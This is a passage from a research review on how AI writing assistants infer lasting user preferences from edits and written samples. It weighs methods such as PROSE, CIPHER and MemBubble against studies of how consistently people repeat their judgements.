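| CIPHER, k = 5 | 1.46 | 0.09 |
| no preferences | 0.00 | −1.00 |

Removing the check lowers similarity by 0.06 points and compliance by 0.05. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues express such differences as percentages of the gap between the scores for writing with no preferences and writing with the true ones, which makes the gains from the check 1.5% and 1.7%. The four scores being compared have standard errors of 0.05 or 0.06, so either gain could be due to chance. The results for each pairing of model and task are a little more encouraging, since the check raised compliance in seven of the eight, though it raised similarity in only five.

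PROSE's total lead over CIPHER is 33% on the same scale. Better prompts alone account for about 21 points of that, based on the row for CIPHER's procedure with PROSE's prompts. Most of the rest comes from repeated comparison and revision. The revisions and the check together use about six times as many tokens as a single inference.

The best threshold also varied by model. Of the five values tried, from 0 to 1, the best was 0.25 for Qwen2.5 7B, 0.5 for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and 0.75 for Qwen2.5 72B. It didn't consistently rise or fall with model strength, since GPT-4o scored highest of the four on a standard knowledge test but had a middle threshold. Perhaps the threshold varies because some models answer "somewhat confirms" more readily than others. A developer who switched models would have to tune it again.

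Pasting the user's samples into the prompt worked better than PROSE on average, the opposite of what Gao and colleagues found for pasted edits. Part of the difference may be that a sample written from scratch shows the whole of the user's style, while an edited text still contains much of the assistant's draft. With GPT-4o alone, PROSE was slightly ahead (1.35 to 1.32). Samples helped most with overall formats, such as a tweet, and descriptions with tone.

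Sixteen people also compared final texts side by side. They preferred PROSE combined with pasted samples to pasted samples alone in 69.4% of cases, and preferred it to CIPHER in 91.8%. They didn't compare PROSE with and without the check, so their preferences don't show whether waiting helps.

### Why the gain was small

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues read the logs and found that some of the check's deletions were sensible. Some deleted components, such as "be concise and direct", described what the model would have done anyway. Others, such as "include personal details about characters", fitted one article and had no effect on the next. Such components rarely contradict the true preferences, and the compliance score counts only whether the true preferences are present, so keeping a harmless extra component doesn't lower the score. The check also made mistakes. For a user who wanted rhetorical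 questions, it deleted "use rhetorical questions sparingly" because the user's texts had too many of them, which also removed the useful part, "use rhetorical questions".

The lengths of the descriptions support this account. The check shortened them in seven of the eight pairings, by 7% to 33%, while the scores barely changed. Even after the check, the descriptions were roughly four to seven times as long as the true preferences.

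But the benchmark contained little false evidence for the check to catch. The researchers instructed each simulated user to "heavily emphasize" its preferences, so nearly every preference should show in every sample. They chose preferences that don't conflict with one another, and each kind of document has its own user, whose identity the assistant knows. Like the simulated user in Gao and colleagues' experiments, these users never make mistakes or change their minds. The only false evidence comes from the model's own misreadings, which were mostly harmless.

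If a real organizer once added a postscript because they forgot to mention parking, PROSE would get the kind of evidence the check is meant to remove. So 1.7% is probably too low an estimate of how much the check helps with inconsistent users. The experiment had no such users, which leaves the size of the error unknown.

### Samples and edits as evidence

One of PLUME's two reasons for not using edits concerns the yes-or-no question that Gao and colleagues put to their simulated user. A draft that follows 65% of the preferences can get the same answer as one that follows all of them, an objection *PREDICT* also raised.

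The other reason is that a draft influences the person who edits it. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues give the example of an assistant that wrongly infers a question-and-answer style and summarizes an article about hot dogs that way. The simulated user, whose preference is a style for young children, rewrites the sentences ("a yummy snack") but keeps the questions as headings, even though it uses no questions when it writes the summary from scratch.

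Applied to edits, PROSE's check could count the assistant's own wording as evidence of the user's preference. Suppose the assistant infers a preference for "Thanks" from one email and writes it in the next three, and the organizer leaves it there. All three revised emails would count as strong confirmation, giving a perfect average of 2, although the organizer typed the word only once. A fairer check would score only the passages the user changed.

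Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues ran the only test of PROSE on edits, using the original tasks and telling every method which source each document came from. On summaries, the average edit distance was 9 with PROSE and 34 with the better version of CIPHER. On emails, it was 14 with PROSE and 12 with CIPHER. The errors are large, and the comparison did not include a version of PROSE without the check. Asking users to write every document themselves, as PLUME does, would remove the influence of drafts but defeat the purpose of having an assistant.

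### Asking for twenty examples

Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) require much more evidence before keeping a preference in *PersonaMem-v3*, a benchmark for assistants that work across several apps. They inferred the preferences of its 200 users from more than a million social media events, with over 4,000 events per user. Each user is a composite of about ten real people.

Nearly 64% of the events are skipped posts. A skip may mean dislike, or that the person was busy or distracted, so Jiang and colleagues infer nothing from a single one. They count skips as a dislike only when many similar ones occur in a short time. CIPHER, by contrast, treats each unchanged draft as a confirmation.

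For every other event, a language model proposes up to three readings, which the researchers intend to be too many at first. For the email to Jack, this procedure would record "prefers 'Thanks'", "prefers short closings" and "prefers an informal tone", then use later emails to choose between them. CIPHER writes only one phrase, so it has to choose immediately.

An inferred preference needs an initial confidence of at least 0.75 for likes or 0.55 for dislikes. It then gains 1 point for each later explicit action that supports it, such as a like or a comment, and 0.5 for each implicit one, such as watching to the end. The threshold for a long-term preference is 20 if the evidence is explicit and 50 if it is implicit. If these thresholds are in points, as the scoring suggests, the implicit route takes 100 events. The threshold for short-term interests, such as those connected with a trip, is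 only 3.

Jiang and colleagues found these values by trial and describe them as specific to their data. A rough calculation shows why the values would be wrong for edits. Raising the probability of a preference from 0.10 to 0.90 takes evidence that multiplies its odds by 81. Twenty events do that if each is about 1.25 times as likely from someone with the preference as from someone without it. That may be realistic for a like, which people give to all sorts of posts. Under the invented rates for "Thanks", an edit is 16 times as likely from someone with the preference, so two edits would be enough if they came from different contexts. Someone who writes 30 emails a term would need most of the term to reach 20 edits.

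### Saying that nothing lasting follows

A learner can also separate lasting preferences from passing ones before it counts anything. *EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) does this for people who choose between two chatbot answers. It prompts a language model to identify the stable preference behind a choice, one that would carry over to other conversations. Unlike CIPHER's prompt, it lets the model give an empty answer if it can't reasonably infer such a preference.

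However, the system uses the model's internal representation of the choice, a list of numbers, rather than its written answer. It matches this list to the nearest of 64 or 256 patterns learned from all users together. It represents each person as a set of these patterns and combines the set with the current conversation to predict what they will want. It's therefore hard to tell how often the model finds that a choice shows nothing.

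On conversations from 1,500 people in 75 countries, a judge using the resulting descriptions picked the person's chosen answer 59.4% of the time, compared with 56.3% without any personalization, 57.5% with a written summary of the person's stable traits, and 57.6% without the shared patterns. These gains are small, given margins of error above 1 point. The method's advantage was larger for conversations unlike the person's earlier ones, where its accuracy fell by 0.043, compared with 0.144 and 0.178 for two rival methods. This suggests that the separation helps a learner avoid carrying habits into the wrong setting.

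The way Zhang and colleagues separate stable from dynamic preferences has a drawback for writing assistants. A separate prompt, which produces the training descriptions, classifies personality, values and identity as "stable" and style, tone and format as "dynamic". An organizer's lifelong dislike of "Best regards" would count as dynamic by definition, however many emails confirmed it.

### Confidence that rises and falls

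Several systems from 2026 adjust the strength of a preference as evidence comes in. The examples closest to draft editing come from related tasks.

*Designing with Cinematic Language* (2026) describes a video-editing assistant that learns from the settings its users choose, change and undo. A new preference starts as observed, then becomes tentative and later corroborated as similar choices follow. If choices go the other way, it becomes contradicted and is finally retired. *Promptile* (2026) describes a tool that suggests text fragments for a user's prompts and learns from the user's edits to them. If the user keeps rewriting a certain kind of fragment, the tool keeps the rewritten version and favours it in similar contexts. If the user often removes a fragment in a particular situation, the tool ranks it lower in similar ones.

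*PEAM* (2026) covers a phone assistant that picks network settings, and its way of testing new rules would suit writing well. A new rule starts out "silent", meaning the assistant doesn't act on it but checks whether the user independently makes the choice it predicts. Two matches in a row activate the rule, and its confidence then moves up or down in fixed steps. In a writing assistant, the silent rule would be to sign off with "Thanks". The drafts would keep ending with "Best regards", and the assistant would check whether the organizer changed it to "Thanks". The assistant's own output couldn't produce false confirmations, but the organizer would have to make the correction two more times. *PEAM* also bans a rule permanently once its confidence falls low enough, so the assistant couldn't use the rule even if the user later came to prefer it.

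In *CAPTURE*, Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026) study assistants that remember what users say, where a false memory may come from an attacker. They also reduce confidence over time, multiplying the confidence in a memory by $e^{-\gamma t}$, where $t$ is the number of days since something last confirmed it. The rate $\gamma$ is 0.01 for stable traits, 0.1 for preferences tied to a project and 0.5 for passing goals, which gives half-lives of about 69 days, 7 days and 33 hours. When they let the system learn the three rates, the rates converged and the system was 3.1 points worse at following genuine changes. The system quarantines doubtful claims so that they can't affect any answer, and drops them if nothing confirms them within about 14 days.

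Kim and colleagues tested whether holding back doubtful interpretations helps on its own. Their system has a profile, a buffer for unsettled interpretations, and a rulebook that records how much evidence each user's behaviour requires. In tagging movies, the full system was right 53.1% of the time, compared with 48.2% when it was retrained without the buffer and the rulebook. Adding only the buffer (48.5%) or only the rulebook (48.6%) helped little. In predicting book ratings, the average error was larger with only the buffer (0.604) than with neither (0.596). Waiting apparently helps only if the system also has a good rule for when to stop. That rule seems to differ between people, because giving users someone else's rulebook made the predictions worse on every measure.

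### What waiting costs

The user has to correct one more document for each extra example a learner needs. If a kind of document comes up $n$ times, a learner that acts correctly after one example saves the user $n-1$ corrections. A learner that needs $k$ examples loses a share $(k-1)/(n-1)$ of that saving. With 40 documents of a kind, as in Gao and colleagues' summaries, waiting for a second example loses under 3%, and waiting for twenty loses about half. With three documents, waiting for a second loses half. An organizer who writes two reports to a funder, a year apart, has to correct both if the learner needs two examples, so the learner saves no corrections.

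Several of these methods also handle rare documents poorly. Quarantine on Hossain and colleagues' schedule would drop a preference about funders' reports about fifty weeks before the next report. PROSE's check could do worse if it found no earlier report and fetched emails instead, because the emails would be neutral about the report's style or contradict it, and PROSE would delete the components that apply only to reports. Most of the readings in Kim and colleagues' buffer were still unresolved at the end of the record.

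Waiting also has to prevent mistakes to be worthwhile. In Gao and colleagues' summaries, a right guess saved roughly 208 tokens and a wrong one added roughly 160. If one edit makes it 70% likely that the user wants the same style next time, acting at once saves 98 tokens on average on the next summary. If the probability is 30%, acting at once adds 50 tokens on average, so waiting is better. Waiting helps most when users don't notice mistakes, because a user who corrects every wrong draft limits the mistake to one document and provides a second example anyway.

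Designers often rely on assumptions to decide when to keep a preference. *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (2026) compares ways of treating a possible memory and favours the weaker commitment when the evidence is evenly balanced, because a wrong lasting entry affects later behaviour. It acknowledges that nobody measured the harm from committing too strongly or too weakly.

A learner can keep a narrow preference on less evidence than a general one. Kim and colleagues' system marks a preference as situational if it holds under a named condition, and as general only if it holds under at least two different conditions. A writing assistant with that rule could use "Thanks" in the next request to a peer after one edit, but wait for an edit in another setting before using it elsewhere. An edit to the funder's first report would likewise help with the second.

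The evidence can also come from the user's own words. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) turns a single explicit correction to a coding assistant, such as a request to clean up temporary files before finishing, into a lasting rule with its own scope. If the meaning or scope remains unclear, the rule stays inactive. On later tasks without further corrections, an assistant built on GPT-5.6 Luna and using TellOnce broke the simulated users' preferences in 34.7% of checks on one benchmark, compared with 73.6% for the best competing memory method. However, these users stated what they wanted, which an organizer who replaces "Best regards" with "Thanks" without comment has not done.

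## How consistent human editors are

Waiting for a second edit helps only if people who hold a preference act on it again. Simulated users nearly always do, because every edit they make follows a fixed instruction. Felix Gröner and Erin Chiou, in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, ran the same kind of experiment with simulated users and then with people.

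Gröner and Chiou simplified the set-up of Gao and colleagues. GPT-4o summarized Wikipedia articles, and the user revised each summary for an audience that stayed the same throughout. The assistant used one of three methods. The first, a baseline, learned nothing. The second added the last five pairs of original and revised summaries to the prompt. In the third, GPT-4o inferred the user's preferences after each edit and merged them into a running list. They measured editing with BERTScore, an automatic score for how similar two texts are in meaning, which is 1 when the user changes nothing.

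GPT-4o also simulated the users, who wrote for four audiences. Both learning methods beat the baseline after a single edit, and neither improved detectably after that, although each run had 20 articles. On this evidence alone, one edit seems enough to teach such a system everything it can learn.

Gröner and Chiou got a different result with people. They recruited 76 adults, gave each of them ten summaries, and assigned them to write either for young children watching television or for busy managers. They analysed the work of 30. The baseline group and the group with pasted examples showed no significant improvement between the first summary and the last. The group with the running list did (p = 0.003), but it had only eight people, all of whom seemed to have cut sentences with little or no rephrasing. This group also waited longer for each new summary because the method needed an extra step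 after each edit. Gröner and Chiou suspect that the more committed participants gave up and the less committed ones stayed. They conclude that learning from edits did not benefit the participants.

A rising score can also mean that the editor is making less effort. The study's data show how closely editing follows opinion, because each participant rated how well a summary suited its audience, from 0 to 100, before revising it. The correlation between that rating and the edit distance was −0.32, so the ratings account for only about a tenth of the variation in how much people changed the text. Edit distance is therefore a weak signal of dissatisfaction, at least for paid participants who had been told not to spend too long on each text.

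### Eleven preferences from one edit

Gröner and Chiou give one full entry from the running list. The draft described NotebookLM, a Google research tool, in 82 words. The participant, who was writing for children, cut it to 35, mainly by removing the release dates and the kinds of customer. From this single edit, GPT-4o inferred eleven preferences, including brevity, fewer specific details, present tense, a factual tone, no imagery and plain formatting.

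Several of the eleven preferences describe the same edit. Deleting the release history shortened the text, removed details and took out most of the past-tense verbs. Others describe things the participant didn't change, such as the draft's lack of imagery. The prompt invited this kind of inference by supplying a checklist of features that included imagery and asking for preferences shown by changes the user had made "(or not made)". The participant's instructions asked for something exciting and fun to listen to, so a preference for no imagery is probably the opposite of what this person was trying to achieve.

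Even a correct inference can be too vague to use. In one case GPT-4o noted that the user "shortened the summary significantly" but did not record either length, and later summaries did not get shorter. The user had cut the summary from 82 words to 35, which could mean they want about 35 words, want a bit less than half of whatever the assistant writes, or dislike release dates. If the lengths were recorded, the next edit could help distinguish the first two explanations. Given a 60-word draft, a user with a fixed target would again cut to about 35 words, while one who cuts by the same proportion would end up near 26. Without the lengths, more edits would only add more notes that the user shortens summaries.

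People also left more of the draft in place than the simulated users did. For the children's audience, the summaries people revised averaged 88 tokens, compared with 157 for GPT-4o's, and scored as harder to read on a standard readability formula. Cutting sentences doesn't remove the difficult words from those that remain. An assistant that tried to learn an editor's taste in vocabulary from those texts would mostly be learning from its own word choices.

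### What an untouched first summary means

Of the 76 recruits, 64 finished. Gröner and Chiou dropped 18 who took under five minutes, too little time to read ten summaries. They dropped another 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged, because they assumed that a summary written before any learning always needs editing. Those 16 were more than a third of the 46 people who had spent at least five minutes on the task.

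This rule treats an unchanged draft as a lack of effort, whereas CIPHER treats it as approval. The rule is defensible for the children's audience, since a default summary of an encyclopedia article is unlikely to suit a television programme. It is much less defensible for managers, because a careful person writing for them could easily have found nothing to fix. Participants rated the drafts about 22 points more suitable for managers than for children, and in the simulation the baseline did about as well as the learning methods when the readers were executives.

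Gröner and Chiou reran the analysis with the 16 excluded participants added back and again found a significant improvement only with the running list. They report p = 0.002 for it, but the t-value they give (2.24, with 14 degrees of freedom) corresponds to about 0.02, which is still significant but weaker evidence. Including the 16 also raised the correlation between the ratings and BERTScore from 0.37 to 0.49, so the untouched summaries tended to be ones that people had rated well. Some of the excluded participants may have liked what they saw, and others may have given a high rating without much thought. Comparing each person's rating of the first summary with their decision to leave it alone would be a fairer test of effort than the decision by itself, but a writing assistant doesn't have the rating.

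A more basic limit is that the experiment can't show whether participants' own preferences last. Every participant wrote for an assigned audience, so the results show how people carry out somebody else's wish, and nobody edited the same summary twice.

### Making the same judgement twice

Research on annotators, the people who label texts to provide training data, comes closer to that test. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers label 50 texts for each of four tasks, then label them again two weeks later. The sixteen people who completed both rounds matched their own earlier label 74.2% of the time. Two different people gave the same label 66.7% of the time, so a person's earlier label predicted their later one only slightly better than someone else's label did.

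The figure probably understates how consistent people are in everyday choices, because Abercrombie and colleagues picked texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Every participant was inconsistent, not just a few careless ones. The most consistent repeated 81.5% of their labels and the least consistent 67.5%.

A match rate can be turned into a rough estimate of how reliably people act on a leaning. Suppose that a person has a settled answer to each item and gives it with probability $a$, independently on each occasion. With two possible labels, the answers match with probability

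$$a^2 + (1-a)^2.$$

One task, marking texts as offensive or not, had a match rate of 74.4%, which makes $a$ about 0.85. In the seminar example, an organizer with a leaning toward "Thanks" acted on it 80% of the time. This invented figure implies a match rate of 68%, close to the 69.2% that Abercrombie and colleagues measured for sentiment judgements, though the comparison is loose because that task had three labels. If editing works like this, an organizer will treat two similar emails differently about a quarter to a third of the time without having changed their mind. A learner that discarded a preference at the first contradiction would therefore discard many real ones. The calculation assumes that people have a settled answer to return to, which may not be true for hard items.

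Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that repeated labels would show why people disagree. If each person answers consistently but people differ from one another, the item is a matter of perspective. If people also contradict themselves, the item is ambiguous or difficult. This reasoning resembles Kelley's tests of consistency and consensus. Only 14.5% of the items fit the pattern for personal perspective, while 36.5% fit the pattern for ambiguity. Two researchers then read the items and labelled each one subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. They often disagreed with each other, and their labels did not predict how consistent the crowdworkers had been. So even trained readers could not tell matters of taste from sources of confusion, and CIPHER relies on GPT-4 to make a similar distinction for every edit.

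Editors are much more consistent when they have a rule to follow. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a single specialist corrected the output of a parser, a program that labels the grammar of sentences, on medieval Latin documents. The documents are formulaic, so the same phrases recurred weeks or months later, and the specialist had no record of the earlier decisions. The corrections agreed between 99.3% and 100% of the time, depending on the kind of label. The specialist calls this an upper bound, since it is easiest to be consistent on repeated phrases. Of the repeat studies here, this one is the closest in form to editing an AI draft, because the person was correcting a machine's output. But it concerns questions that have right answers, so an organizer who always puts the weekday before the date may be just as consistent, while one who sometimes softens the tone probably isn't.

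People may also be more consistent about where they edit than about what they change. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had an expert reader divide three Sumerian myths into segments and name the function of each, then do it again months later. The reader cut the texts in much the same places but named the segments differently. The sequence of functions was much the same, except that it started one step earlier or later. This was one reader doing an unusual task. If the result holds for editing, it would be safer to store "this user usually changes the closing" than "this user wants 'Thanks'".

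| What people did twice | Gap | How well the two answers agreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| corrected a parser's labels, following a scheme | weeks or months | 99.3% to 100% identical |
| decided whether a word refers to something | two weeks | 80.5% identical |
| marked a text as offensive or not | two weeks | 74.4% identical |
| decided whether one sentence follows from another | two weeks | 72.6% identical |
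| judged the sentiment of a text | two weeks | 69.2% identical |
| rated how similar two chatbot answers are, from 1 to 5 | "substantial delay" | never more than one point apart |

The last row comes from *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where raters saw each repeated pair with the two answers in reverse order. Its result looks better than the others partly because it gives credit for near misses, which aren't possible with labels such as "offensive" or a choice between two closings.

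The time between repeated questions also affects consistency. Abercrombie and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and found two that had varied this gap, one from minutes to days and the other from a week to a month. In both, people became less consistent as the gap grew. A preference that seems firm over one afternoon may therefore look less firm after a month, and a test that repeats its questions in one session will overstate how long the answers last.

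### Rating the same film again

Recommender systems, which suggest films or products, have much longer records. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports 1,444 cases in which a member of the film site MovieLens rated the same film twice, with a median gap of three years. The two ratings were identical only 49% of the time, but they correlated at 0.86 and put a member's films in the same order 86% of the time. Members' preferences therefore mostly lasted even when their exact ratings changed. Some members may have rated a film again because they rewatched it and changed their opinion, in which case these cases understate how stable most members' opinions are.

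This suggests that a user's broad preference will probably last longer than a particular wording. An organizer who writes "Thanks" this year may write "Many thanks" next year and still find "Best regards" too stiff. CIPHER's short phrases suit that pattern better than stored copies of old edits would, as long as each phrase is broader than a single word like "Thanks" and more specific than "shortened".

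In any study of this kind, people who remember their first answer can repeat it. Chen and colleagues found 238 cases in the MovieLens records in which members said they had not seen a film and guessed how they would rate it, although they had rated it at least a month before, and typically about four years before. They had presumably forgotten, but their guesses still correlated at 0.67 with the old ratings, so their taste seems to have lasted longer than their memory. These were heavy users of the site, and the films were mostly well known. The finding shows that a liking for a film can last for years, but a habit of phrasing may be more or less durable.

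*Denoising explicit feedback for recommender systems* (Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues, 2011), a patent application from the telecoms company Telefónica, describes a way to clean rating data by asking people to rate some items again. If the two answers differ by more than a set threshold, the system deletes the rating. Otherwise, it keeps the milder answer, the one closer to the middle of the scale. With a threshold of 1 on a five-point scale, a 5 followed by a 4 becomes a 4, and a 5 followed by a 2 is deleted. The inventors prefer the milder answer because it influences later recommendations less and so does less damage if it is wrong. They also found that re-asking about extreme ratings improved recommendations more than re-asking about middling ones, although middling ratings are typically less consistent.

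Edits have a scope rather than a scale, so choosing the narrower scope is the natural counterpart of choosing the milder rating. If an organizer writes "Thanks" to Jack but leaves "Best regards" in place for another peer, a cautious learner could apply the preference for "Thanks" only to requests to Jack, instead of deleting it or applying it to every peer. The rule would treat some real context-specific needs as noise, since two different answers to the same item can both be right if the occasions differ.

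Asking people too often can also make their answers unreliable. In *Assessment of Prediction Techniques* (2017), people rated the same photographs five times, with other pictures in between. Their ratings were stable from the second to the fourth round and became significantly more scattered in the fifth. The paper attributes this to fatigue, which leads people to answer at random after enough repetitions. Similarly, someone who has corrected the same closing ten times may well stop bothering, and the record would then make it look as if their preference had faded.

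### Changes that translators did not need to make

Researchers have looked closely at the changes translators make when they revise machine output, which is nearly the same job as editing an AI draft. Some changes are necessary because the machine made an error, while others are preferential, meaning the editor reworded a translation that was already acceptable.

Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, had 20 people revise French machine translations of scientific abstracts to the standard of a French-language journal. Sixteen were experts in language technology, the subject of the abstracts, and four were translators or linguists. For 24 texts that both groups had revised, the researchers marked errors and classified the changes. Good changes to text that was already correct made up 20.4% of the marked items for the experts and 11.3% for the translators.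 These are not shares of all edits, since the marked items include errors. On average, the experts' versions were 12% longer than the machine output and the translators' were 1% longer.

The experts' extra changes may reflect taste, but most of them had been encouraged to revise abstracts of their own papers. An author who replaces one correct term with another may know which one colleagues use. So a change that looks like a preference to an annotator may be one the document needs, for a reason only the editor knows.

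The share of stylistic changes also depends heavily on the kind of text. In *Confident but Wrong* (2026), a language model sorted 200 revised Sinhala translations from each of three domains, and in literature it classed 49.5% of the revisions as purely stylistic. In a smaller sample that the researchers read by hand, most news revisions fixed punctuation and spelling, while revisions to Wikipedia articles were a mixture. Three native speakers checked 100 of the literary examples and agreed with one another reasonably well. A learner could use figures like these to set its starting probabilities, treating an edit to a personal letter as more likely to be stylistic than an edit to a room booking. But a stylistic edit doesn't necessarily reflect a personal preference. Some of the literary revisions replaced a foreign loanword with a native one, and most editors of such texts may do the same.

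Editors also change things for no clear reason. *Correct Me If You Can* (2020) reports, from a manual inspection of corrected translations, that editors rewrote sentences that were already adequate and fluent. They also left in errors of meaning that didn't disturb the flow of a sentence when a more obvious mistake elsewhere in it needed fixing. In one case, the machine had altered the name of a piece of software and the editors kept the wrong name. Nobody prefers a wrong name, so we can't assume that editors approve of everything they leave unchanged. Some participants marked the faulty words instead of rewriting them, and they were less prone to unnecessary changes because marking leaves less room for them. Marking also provides less information, because it shows which words the person rejected but not what they would have written.

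Editors vary greatly in how often they leave text alone. *DivEMT* (2022), which covers translation from English into six languages, reports large differences between translators in how many machine-translated sentences they accepted unchanged. An untouched draft is fairly good evidence of approval from someone who edits almost everything, but very little evidence from someone who accepts most sentences. The seminar example assumed a chance that the organizer would leave an unwanted "Best regards" in place. A learner could instead estimate this chance for each user by counting how often that user edits anything.

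These translation studies don't measure whether an editor who makes a preferential change once will make it again. They compare groups, languages and kinds of text, rather than the same editor at different times. The repeat studies follow the same person over time, but they record labels and ratings, not edits. Neither set measures how often a person who changes "Best regards" to "Thanks" in March does so again in June. Developers could measure this from an assistant's own logs if they occasionally let it use the old closing again for users who had once changed it.

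### How much text it takes to recognise a style

Another way to look for lasting preferences is to ask how much of a person's writing it takes to recognise them, which researchers have studied in order to identify the authors of anonymous texts. In *Does size matter?*, Maciej Eder (2015) cut texts by known authors into samples of different lengths and tested how long a sample had to be for a computer to match it reliably to its author, mostly from how often very common words occur. He needed around 5,000 words for novels in English, German, Polish and Hungarian, and about 2,500 for Latin prose.

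An edit supplies very little of a person's own writing by that standard. The participant who cut the NotebookLM summary to 35 words used about eight that were not in the draft. At that rate, collecting 5,000 of the person's own words would take more than 600 edits, or about twenty terms for an organizer who writes 30 emails a term. Counting the whole revised text would reach 5,000 words sooner, but the assistant wrote most of those words.

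The comparison is too harsh, because the tasks differ. Attribution distinguishes writers by habits they hardly notice, such as how often they use "of" or "but". A preference for "Thanks" is a single visible choice, and two or three examples in different settings can establish it. Eder's figures apply more to systems that claim to learn a person's whole style, for which one edit is far too little.

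Shorter texts can be enough to identify a writer if the learner already knows a great deal about how people differ. In *Idiosyncratic but not Arbitrary*, Jian Zhu and David Jurgens (2021) trained a neural network on Amazon reviews and Reddit comments by a very large number of authors. The network could then identify authors from short texts, and Zhu and Jurgens found that individual styles were often both distinctive and consistent. Because the network had learned from other people's writing which features tend to separate one person from another, it could learn more from a few sentences by a new person. An assistant with many users could do something similar with edits, learning from all of them which kinds of change tend to recur in the same person's work.

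Consistency in that study is an average over many features of people's unaided writing. A writer can have a recognisable style overall and still close every email differently, so the average gives little support to any one inferred preference.

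## Whether models can tell temporary, lasting and changed preferences apart

After a term of emails, the organizer's record will mix lasting preferences with temporary needs, changes of mind and mistakes. Researchers have tested whether language models can tell these apart, but the tests use conversations rather than edits to a draft. A real or simulated user chats with an assistant, which then has to answer a new request in a way that suits that user.

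Conversation tests still provide some evidence about learning from edits. A learner that works from edits has to put a preference into words, then decide where it applies and for how long. Conversation tests examine the second step, where it hardly matters whether "prefers short, friendly closings" came from an edit or from something the user said. They show little about the first step, because the users mostly talk about what they like. A model that fails these tests would probably also fail with edits, but passing them shows only that a model can do the second step, which is the easier one.

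### Stable and situational preferences

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Static Profiles* that a person's preferences can conflict from one context to the next, and that earlier work treated preferences as fixed or as changing only with time. They divide preferences into stable ones, which hold across contexts, and situational ones, which depend on context. These match the lasting preference and the context-specific need. Their dataset, S2Pref, has 10,000 entries, each built on a dialogue that shows a stable or situational preference without stating it.

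The dataset comes with three tasks, which test whether a model prioritises signals from the current context, whether it takes steps to resolve an ambiguity, and how efficiently it infers what the user prefers. For the seminar organizer, the first would mean letting "this is a letter to the dean" outweigh a general liking for "Thanks". The second would mean noticing that the record doesn't show how to address the dean, and the third would mean working this out from few messages. But every entry expresses a preference, so S2Pref doesn't test whether a model can recognise when a dialogue shows none, as an assistant that learns from edits often has to do.

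*PairPref* (2026) tests whether models act on the same distinction. Its 1,227 pairs cover 45 preferences about things like food, film and daily routines. Each pair has one request and two situations, and the stored preference should guide the answer only in the first. The situations vary in who else is present, the occasion, who benefits, how much time there is and the user's physical or emotional state, among other things. A model passes a pair only if it uses the preference in the first situation, does not use it in the second, and gives a suitable reply in both. A model that always or never applies stored preferences therefore scores zero. In about half of the pairs, the first situation also contains an extra detail that does not stop the preference from applying, which catches models that drop a preference at any sign of something unusual. Developers of writing assistants could build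 the same test from two emails that differ only in the recipient.

### One-off requests that become standing preferences

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MemBubble*, studied whether stored preferences narrow the range of an assistant's answers. They needed preferences that people had expressed in natural conversations, so they started from two public collections of about a million conversations each between people and chatbots. They then had to separate lasting preferences from passing ones.

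DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model, read the conversations that passed some initial filters and listed what each showed about the user, with a word-for-word quotation as evidence. Its instructions excluded one-off task requests and described finding nothing as a common result. GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from another company, then checked separately whether the conversation showed what each entry claimed about the user and whether the entry claimed more than the conversation supported.

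The verifier's instructions include the example of a user who once asks for a code snippet in ANSI C, a standard version of the C programming language. An entry stating that the user prefers C examples in ANSI C has the right subject but mistakes a single request for a lasting preference. The verifier labels this error "one_off_requirement". It uses another label, "overgeneralized", for an entry that overstates a real preference. Tan and colleagues discarded every entry that failed either check.

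An organizer who has changed "Best regards" to "Thanks" once is much like the ANSI C user, and this verifier would presumably reject "prefers 'Thanks'" as a lasting preference. But the verifier can only accept or reject. A writing assistant would do better to save "wanted 'Thanks' in a request to Jack", which is a safe entry and useful the next time the organizer writes to Jack.

Two people judged 200 candidates from this step without seeing the verifier's decisions. They agreed with each other 93.5% of the time and with the verifier 86.0% and 90.5% of the time. These figures cover both checks together, so they don't show how reliably a model spots one-off requirements. At the next step, two more models judged whether each preference was clear and stable and whether it suited the benchmark in other ways. The two people agreed with each other on only 81.0% of candidates at that step.

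The finished benchmark has 1,000 examples from 985 conversations, out of roughly two million. The filters removed conversations for many reasons, including length and duplication, so the proportion that remained can't be used to estimate how often people reveal lasting preferences.

In one of their initial filters, Tan and colleagues removed conversations dominated by rewriting, translating, polishing, proofreading or summarizing, because these "typically express temporary requirements rather than stable preferences". A message matched the filter if it had a phrase such as "rephrase" or "shorten" near the start and also contained a long block of text. The filter removed a conversation if the first message matched or if at least half of the user's messages did. The judges later dropped any remaining preference that concerned only tone, length or formatting, or that applied only to a text the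 user had supplied.

By this reasoning, a change to a draft is among the least trustworthy signs of a lasting preference, which is the opposite of how CIPHER treats it. But the researchers assumed this and didn't measure it. Their procedure looks at one conversation at a time, so it couldn't have detected a user who asks for shorter texts every week. Style preferences also didn't suit their test questions, which ask for one item from a class, such as a programming language or a musician.

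The assumption still seems right for a single instruction, since most requests to shorten a text are probably about that text alone. That supports starting with a low probability that one edit reflects a lasting preference, as the calculation for the organizer did with its invented 0.10. Edits still matter, because a taste in closings or sentence length shows up in rewriting and style tasks and in few other places. A benchmark that leaves out those tasks can't test whether models would recognise such a taste.

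### Preferences in the wrong place

Tan and colleagues ultimately measured how a stored preference affects requests it was not about. One user had praised the jazz guitarist Pat Metheny as a genius who opened new musical horizons. The test request was to name one musician to represent a country at a diplomatic event. Without memory, GPT-5.6 Luna gave four different names over ten attempts, most often the cellist Yo-Yo Ma. With four of the five memory systems, it named Metheny all ten times, and with the fifth, nine times. Several answers chose Metheny, an American, to represent France, presumably because the user had written in French.

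With memory, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer in substance all ten times for about 34% of the 1,000 requests, averaged over the five memory systems. Without memory, the figure was about 6%. When the model received the user's whole conversation history instead of a few retrieved memories, the figure was 9.5%, and in the Metheny case the model never named him. Tan and colleagues concede that people can argue about whether a given preference applies to a given request. One suggestion of Metheny is easy to defend, but suggesting him all ten times is harder to justify.

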